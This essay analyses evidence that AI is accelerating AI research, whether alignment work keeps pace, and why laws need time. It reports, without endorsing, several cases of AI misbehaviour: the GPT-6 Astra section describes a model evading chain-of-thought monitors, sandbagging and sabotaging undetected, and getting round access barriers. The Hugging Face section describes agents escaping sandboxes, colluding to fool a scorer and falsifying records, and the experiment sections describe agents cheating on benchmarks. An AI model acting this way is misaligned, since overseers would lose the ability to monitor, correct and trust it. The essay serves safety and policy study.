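The philosopher Toby Ord thinks compute may still have misled METR in another way. According to Rodriguez, Ord notes that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, but five of those 19 points came from a single jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year. That is 1.4 times the old pace, which is the figure Ord arrives at. Such a jump can happen even if training compute grows at a steady average rate, because a company does not divide it evenly among its models.

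More data should eventually show whether the line returns to its old slope, as it would after a one-off jump, or stays steep, as it would after a real acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models already rule out a simple jump. With only the public models, he writes, someone could still have claimed that Mythos was a step up and nothing else had changed. However, three models in about four months are not many, and Ord's figure is just outside METR's statistical interval but well inside its wider range.

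Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied instead that test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That evidence may well give METR good reason to believe the finding, but outsiders cannot examine it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. When METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and different selections of benchmarks and models, nearly all the results were around two.

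METR acknowledges that its baseline could also be unrepresentative. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. METR's estimate is also smaller when it compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies instead of with Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the doubling would be specific to Anthropic and would probably end once it had caught up.

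Progress can also speed up without AI helping with the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. People invented these models, so evidence of acceleration is only the first half of the case for premise 2.

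The AECI also mostly measures performance on tasks that are easy to grade, such as writing a program that passes its tests. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, METR acknowledges that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further just before it finished, and models have sometimes achieved more outside the tests than their index scores suggested. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's benchmark scores have not accelerated much, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

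### AI's share of the acceleration

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though METR stresses that the number is very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With Ord's figure of 1.4 and the same share, AI would be making it about 1.3 times as fast.

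Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is redacted. The published part mostly rules out other explanations. METR thinks a sudden increase in hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for a year. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One described finding promising directions because colleagues can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

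Rodriguez adds that the timing fits, because the line gets steeper in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But the timing does little to show that AI explains most of the acceleration now. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic similarly noted an upward bend in its models' capabilities and attributed it to research advances that people had made "without meaningful assistance" from the models of the time. So if AI does explain most of the acceleration now, it became the main cause partway through.

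Ruling out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration does not rule out other uses of compute. Anthropic also needs chips to run the AI that does the research, and by August about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It makes sense to credit the agents' work to AI, but if much of the acceleration came from moving chips to agents, a company could not keep speeding up research this way indefinitely, because it would run out of chips to move. The acceleration would last longer if each generation of agents did better work on the same number of chips.

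People still direct most of this work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and only rarely by contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades tasks by how much of the work AI does, from AL0 (none) to AL5 (all of it, fully autonomously). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26 per cent of the measured research and development work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work.

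In Dean Ball's terms, METR found weak recursion. It looked for signs that the process would soon run out of algorithmic advances, data, or chips for training and experiments, and found nothing likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The absence of a bottleneck would also show only that progress could keep accelerating, not that the feedback loop already sustains itself.

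### More code than progress

Before METR published, the best-known numbers came from Favaro and Clark's June paper. Besides Claude's 80 per cent share of merged code, the paper reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before. This does not mean that Anthropic was developing models eight times as fast.

One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. Another is that when code becomes easier to write, people write things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a tool for displaying test results would save a team a day's work but take a week to build without AI. Nobody would build it by hand, but an engineer using AI could finish it in an hour and truthfully report having done a week's work, although the company has gained only a day. gentic.news gives an example in which Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API,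 the interface other programs use to access its models. Such fixes, like code for a billing page, do little to help develop the next model.

The June paper also described a task closer to AI research: making a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. The comparison shows how much better the newer model is at this kind of problem, but it does not mean that training at Anthropic became 52 times faster, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, which started from highly optimised code, the gains were very small.

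Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than speeding up a given piece of code. Favaro and Clark reported a test of this on 129 selected moments from real research. Claude chose a better next step than the person had in 64 per cent of them, but only about 20 per cent of the time where the person had chosen well. The 64 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on which moments were selected, and would have been higher if the sample had included more human mistakes. Even so, an assistant that often spots bad decisions is useful if the researcher can tell when to follow its advice.

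Employees give the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering and partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's formula, making 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast would make the work as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, so an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with METR's much lower estimate.

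People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut the time by almost 40 per cent.

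The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises later data suggesting that newer tools do save developers time. But the method had become unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they leave out the tasks where they would miss AI most, the trial underestimates how much it helps. The 2025 trial still shows that there was a gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were, but nobody can tell how large that gap is now because no group is working without AI.

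METR has since gone back to asking people, surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, but METR doubts the effect is that large. The survey question is better than the one in the Slack polls because it concerns the value of the work, not just the amount.

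Outside estimates from before METR's assessment were lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* took a similar view, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected overall progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz. After reading METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. The report evidently persuaded specialists who had thought carefully about the question, although they had seen no more of the redacted evidence than anyone else.

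### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Rodriguez describes this as the point at which AI speeds up research enough "to make two years of progress in one". By then, Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

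Anthropic periodically reports on such risks, and METR reviews some of the reports. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had given METR a confidential supplement, which included an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, framing and questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR believed this was happening.

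Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs of acceleration and was using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily in its own work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives Model 2's score as 62.8 per cent on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic nevertheless believed it was below the threshold, because progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

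METR later compared this public report with a confidential version and other internal data. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez writes that METR's calculation with Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. So "less than a factor of 2" was true, but readers could not have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the August report covered events only up to 15 July, before two of the three newest models existed.

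Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September, and its Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 later that autumn. After METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold depends partly on what the doubling is measured against. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". This compares the present with the past, so it counts everything that speeds up research, including people's good ideas. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This comparison counts only AI's contribution. By METR's central estimates, in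 October Anthropic had reached a doubling by the first comparison but was at about 1.7 times by the second. The first is easier to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October, as reported in KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In a November version, the company declared that it had crossed its own threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do. On the day METR published, McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, where the company stood against its policy, and new security measures.

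A safety disclosure in a prospectus carries some weight because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors. Still, Anthropic has reasons both to understate the number, which would postpone obligations under its own policy, and to overstate it. A high number helps sell shares because, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. In August the company reported less acceleration than METR later found, which does not fit well with the suspicion that it exaggerates to attract attention.

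### OpenAI's research intern

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. The main source on OpenAI is the company itself, which focuses on how much research its systems can do by themselves. Its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal, for March 2028, is a system that can do the work of an AI researcher.

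The agents still need a lot of supervision. Help Net Security, a news site, reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam saw no upward trend in how OpenAI's models perform on real research tasks and argued that the promised acceleration was not visible.

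Naam and METR could both be right, because even if models are no better at completing a whole research task alone, they can still save researchers more and more time on the parts they do well, such as writing code and running experiments that people designed. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from this kind of help. A test that a model passes only by finishing the entire task would not detect this acceleration, and a safety rule that takes effect only once AI can replace a researcher would not apply to it.

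Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's research has sped up as much as Anthropic's, because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic has suggested that all frontier developers regularly publish something like its automation index. It concedes that there is no standard method yet, so even if they all did, a higher score at one company might only mean that the company grades more generously.

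## Whether alignment research would fall behind

Faster progress in AI capabilities puts safety at a disadvantage only if alignment research speeds up less. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI also doubled the pace of alignment research, developers would reach the same milestones in capabilities and alignment in the same order, only sooner. Premise 3 of the argument for an option to pause is that alignment research will not keep up with capabilities.

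### How a gap opens

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is 24 months away and developers need 24 months of safety work to be ready for it. Without help from AI, they finish just in time. If AI makes capabilities research 2 times faster but safety work only 1.2 times faster, the capability arrives after 12 months, when developers have done 14.4 months' worth of safety work. The remaining 9.6 months' worth takes them another 8 months, during which the capability exists without the safety work it needs. If AI doubles the speed of both, developers finish the safety work when the capability arrives, after 12 months.

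More generally, let T be the months until the capability arrives and S the months of safety work, both at the old pace. If AI speeds them up by factors of c and s, then

gap = S/s − T/c

If AI speeds up capabilities and safety research equally, it doesn't create a gap between them, and it shortens any existing gap. Suppose capabilities research takes 24 months and the safety work takes 30. The safety work would finish six months late without AI, but only three months late if AI doubled the speed of both. On this model, faster research is bad for alignment only if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

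AI doesn't have to be bad at safety work to produce a speedup factor as low as 1.2. By Amdahl's law, it produces that factor if it doubles the speed of a third of the work and doesn't speed up the rest. So premise 3 depends on how much of alignment research AI cannot speed up.

The example also assumes that someone can tell when the safety work is finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers what happens if nobody can. A research programme run largely by AI agents might fail to find a way to align the next model, in which case developers would at least know that they needed more time. It might instead produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, and developers would then go ahead without realising that alignment research had fallen behind.

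### Why alignment research might speed up less

To improve a model's programming, researchers can train it, test it on a set of problems, change the training and test it again. AI agents can run this loop by themselves because they can use the score to see what worked. The equivalent test for alignment would be to put the model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues explain that nobody can safely do that, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge what these imply about the model's behaviour elsewhere. They borrow a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, between "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree about what counts as success, and "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Alignment research contains more of the fuzzy tasks.

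Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble: anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. The difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without evidence in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Experiments eventually corrected them, but the experiment that corrects a mistake about alignment might be releasing a misaligned model.

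Capabilities research has fuzzy problems too, and METR acknowledged that progress on messy tasks may not have sped up as much as its index did. But the difference between the two fields still matters, because some dangerous capabilities are easy to score. Hacking, for example, can be scored by checking whether the agent broke into the target.

Some evidence also takes a long time to appear, however quickly researchers work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents try hundreds of ways to improve a model's behaviour, which was possible because each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. They warn that harder failures may show up only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and only in some runs. In 48 hours an AI researcher can make dozens of half-hour attempts, each building on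 the last, but it can't finish a three-day trial, even with enough chips to run a thousand at once. Capabilities researchers also have to wait for long training runs, so this supports premise 3 only if alignment researchers wait longer. Chen and colleagues think alignment researchers might, because feedback about capabilities is easier to get.

People can use a trick that makes a model more capable without knowing why it works, as long as scores improve. To rely on a safety result, they need to know whether it will hold in situations nobody has tested, which usually requires understanding why it holds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research will be unusually hard to check. If developers train agents to win human reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, leaving the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think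 to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name.

People can also go badly wrong when they combine evidence from several tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three tests misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All three will miss it 0.1 per cent of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but 10 per cent of the time if they share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so tests they design are more likely to share blind spots than tests designed by different people.

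Faults could also pass from one generation of models to the next. If developers use each model to help align and assess its successor, a misaligned model that passes its assessment will help align and assess the next one. If each handover had an independent 2 per cent chance of letting a serious fault through, the chance that at least one of ten handovers did so would be 18 per cent. Faster research fits those ten handovers into fewer years. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's warning in June that the rare misalignment in today's models could keep "growing more frequent but less understood". In the formula, inherited faults increase S, the amount of safety work developers need to do. But developers can remove faults between generations, and a new model can behave better than the one before it.

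### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says it has managed this with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, but Astra is also harder to check. Models of this kind write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. In most of these tests, researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, so the results are evidence of its abilities rather than its usual behaviour.

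Astra's tendencies seem to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model meets a barrier during ordinary office work, such as a message denying it access. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of trials and Astra in 19 per cent. In another test, OpenAI placed a forbidden shortcut near very hard hacking problems. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for either test.

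A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found signs of such awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This weakens the evidence from good results, though it doesn't prove that Astra would have behaved worse without that awareness. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

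The loss of readable reasoning also makes one of OpenAI's main claims less certain. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI decided what to flag by judging the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating, so part of the improvement could come from less revealing reasoning. The tests with barriers and forbidden shortcuts are less affected because they depend on what the model did. According to Forkast, the system card also found that monitors that see only actions work better on Astra than on Sol, so not every check has become weaker.

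Astra fits the pattern that premise 3 predicts, in which behaviour on known tests improves while it becomes harder to judge how reliable those tests are. But this evidence is a single comparison between two models, and it comes from the company that sells both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during hacking tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test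 had made impossible, and together they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is weaker evidence that alignment research is too slow, because OpenAI already had tools that would have helped. The company was monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, and these can make this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely.

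A team at OpenAI had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how important the team's discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. More alignment research would not have solved this, but a slower pace might have, if it had given people time to follow up on what they saw in May.

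The investigation is better evidence for the claim that people cannot keep up with what AI systems produce. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyse. METR says they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

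More encouragingly, developers can apparently make progress on a failure quickly once they know about it. OpenAI developed its forbidden-shortcut test after the incident, and less than eight weeks after the attack it released a model that never took the shortcut.

### Alignment research by AI agents

If AI can do the work of alignment researchers, alignment research might speed up as much as capabilities research, or more. This is the strongest reply to premise 3, and two experiments with Claude agents have tested it. Both involved Anthropic researchers, so the evidence about the company's models again comes from the company itself.

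The first is Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The arrangement imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems cleverer than they are. The student model was about eight times as large as its teacher, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The experimenters measured how much of the gap between the two models a training method closed:

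share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible score is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 per cent. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

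These two percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The agents started with the code for the human researchers' methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this let the agents tune their methods to the test. Some agents also cheated. On maths problems, one ignored the teacher and had the student always pick the most common answer, which was usually right. Others found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The experimenters disqualified these entries but had not foreseen any of the tricks.

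The best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in programming. The second-best worked in maths but made programming worse. Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training system it uses for its commercial models, and the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented the method badly. They tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. It does show that a method that recovers 97 per cent of the gap on a small model may do very little for a commercial one.

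Anthropic chose this problem because progress on it can be scored, which isn't true of most alignment problems. The experiment could still help with the others indirectly. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a stronger model, people could use the same method to train agents for fuzzy work, such as deciding which research projects are worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of two leading approaches, both of which they think have serious unsolved problems. The other is to break judgements that people cannot make reliably into smaller ones that they can. For now, Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing the tests that agents try to score well on. Agents would then save researchers a great deal of time, but most of the remaining work would be fuzzy.

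### Ten known failures

The second experiment, which Chen and colleagues published in August, was much broader. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, a team of five agents had up to 48 hours to improve a small model's results on three to five tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected any method that made the small model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

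For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the experimenters selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests seems to have been important, because the improvement did not carry over when agents worked towards only one. This may help to explain why the April results transferred so unevenly.

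The experimenters also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people submitted only about four ideas for each failure. The best of 150 will look better than the best of four even if the ideas are equally good on average. But the ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Starting the agents with a human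 idea made no difference to their results.

An early trial on a frontier model also went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, while Anthropic's released version scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards this audit, so the score is weak evidence about alignment in general. Still, the trial is a small example of one model helping to align a more capable one, which plans for automated alignment research depend on.

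The experimenters found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the tests.

The August study adds little to the April one on problems without a score, because people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure that first appears in a frontier model has no test, so the agents have nothing to work towards. This happened with the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI built tests for secret cooperation between its agents after the incident had shown that they were needed.

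### The share of work with a score

The two experiments make it plausible that AI will greatly speed up part of alignment research. Whether that is enough depends on how large that part is. In the invented example, the dangerous capability arrives after 12 months, while the safety work takes 24. Suppose AI makes some of that work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest.

| Share of safety work that becomes ten times faster | Time to finish safety work | Compared with the capability |
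|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 18.6 months | 6.6 months late |
| 50 per cent | 13.2 months | 1.2 months late |
| 75 per cent | 7.8 months | 4.2 months early |

Safety work keeps up if the share is above about 56 per cent. Neither experiment measures the share, which grows when somebody turns a vague worry into a good test and shrinks when a new model fails in an unanticipated way. Premise 3 therefore seems likely to hold for discovering unknown failures and for deciding whether a model is safe, but not for fixing failures that researchers can already measure. Developers need all three before they can rely on a powerful model, so the slowest could delay the others.

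### Access to stronger models

Even if alignment research does fall behind, a pause might not help it catch up. Many alignment problems appear only in capable models, and so do some of the solutions. Wen and colleagues found that several kinds of method mostly failed on small models because the models were too limited, and that these methods might work on better ones. According to Chen and colleagues, some failures are so minor in weak models that nobody builds a test for them, yet they could become dangerous later. Stronger models may also be better alignment researchers, which is partly why Dean Ball thinks safety depends on AI's help. On this view, a pause would keep researchers from studying stronger models and from using them to do alignment research.

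If OpenAI had stopped all training before Astra, for example, its customers would still be using Sol, which behaves worse in OpenAI's tests. Some of Astra's alignment improvements began with the pretraining data, so OpenAI probably could not have added them to Sol afterwards.

However, a pause in the sense used here leaves existing models in use. Researchers could keep studying the strongest of them, including models that companies have not released, and the signs that OpenAI overlooked in May suggest that there is still much to learn from them. A company can also slow down without stopping all training. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards, though OpenAI says this set back its research significantly.

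The objection is stronger against a long pause. In the original example, developers still had 9.6 months' worth of safety work to do when the capability arrived. If they paused just before reaching it, and half of the remaining work required the stronger model, they would run out of useful work after four months. They would then have to train that model, perhaps only for safety tests, or keep waiting with no benefit.

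A pause could also make the next model harder to align. The plan to have each model help align its successor depends on the two differing only slightly. If overhang caused a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, alignment researchers would face a model much further from anything they had studied.

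## Why laws and institutions need time

Favaro and Clark want extra time for "societal structures" as well as for alignment research. They don't define the phrase, but it plausibly covers legislation, regulators, courts, defence against cyber and biological attack, labour markets and public consent. AI can already draft a bill or a software patch in minutes. Most of the slow steps require people to agree on something or wait to see what happens. Anthropic wrote in June that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows, or speed up finding out what a drug does over decades of use.

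### The steps AI cannot shorten

The FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI in the US House of Representatives, is a typical example of why laws need time. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would have stopped states from adding some rules of their own. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month. A new Congress sits in January, and unfinished bills have to start again. AI could write either version, but it can't settle whether federal law should override state law.

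Regulators need staff and technical standards before they can apply a new law, and courts need a real dispute and time to hear both sides before they can rule on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

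Testing drugs and vaccines on people is the slow step in biological defence. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He thinks AI simulations could replace some of the tests, but regulators would first have to decide what evidence to accept. Emergencies can make the process much shorter. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about a year, but that still included months of trials.

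Labour markets adjust when people find or train for different work, and governments can't help the right people until they know which jobs are disappearing. Amodei therefore wants better statistics, along with wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He describes such policies partly as a way to gain time.

Public consent is harder to measure. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate in November. That shows people care about the subject, but not which policy they would accept, and some may have been thinking mainly about data centres near their homes.

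### Legal and technical timescales

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50 per cent reliability. Anthropic wrote in June that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. The AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent reliability. At a doubling every four months, the length grows eightfold in a year.

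| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the EU's rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 12 months | 8-fold |
| Delay to the EU's rules for AI in areas such as recruitment and policing | 16 months | 16-fold |
| One term of the US House of Representatives | 24 months | 64-fold |
| Ban on new state rules in one federal proposal | 36 months | 512-fold |

After a 16-fold increase, a model that can manage 16-hour tasks would manage 256-hour tasks, each equal to more than six weeks of full-time work. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes the three-year ban, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

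The lower rows of the table shouldn't be taken literally. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks to test it on, so nobody knows how well the trend has held since. The tasks also mostly involve software, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

The European dates also make the law look slower than it is. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. In July 2026 legislators postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. But separate rules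 for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, so legislators had to add one during negotiations.

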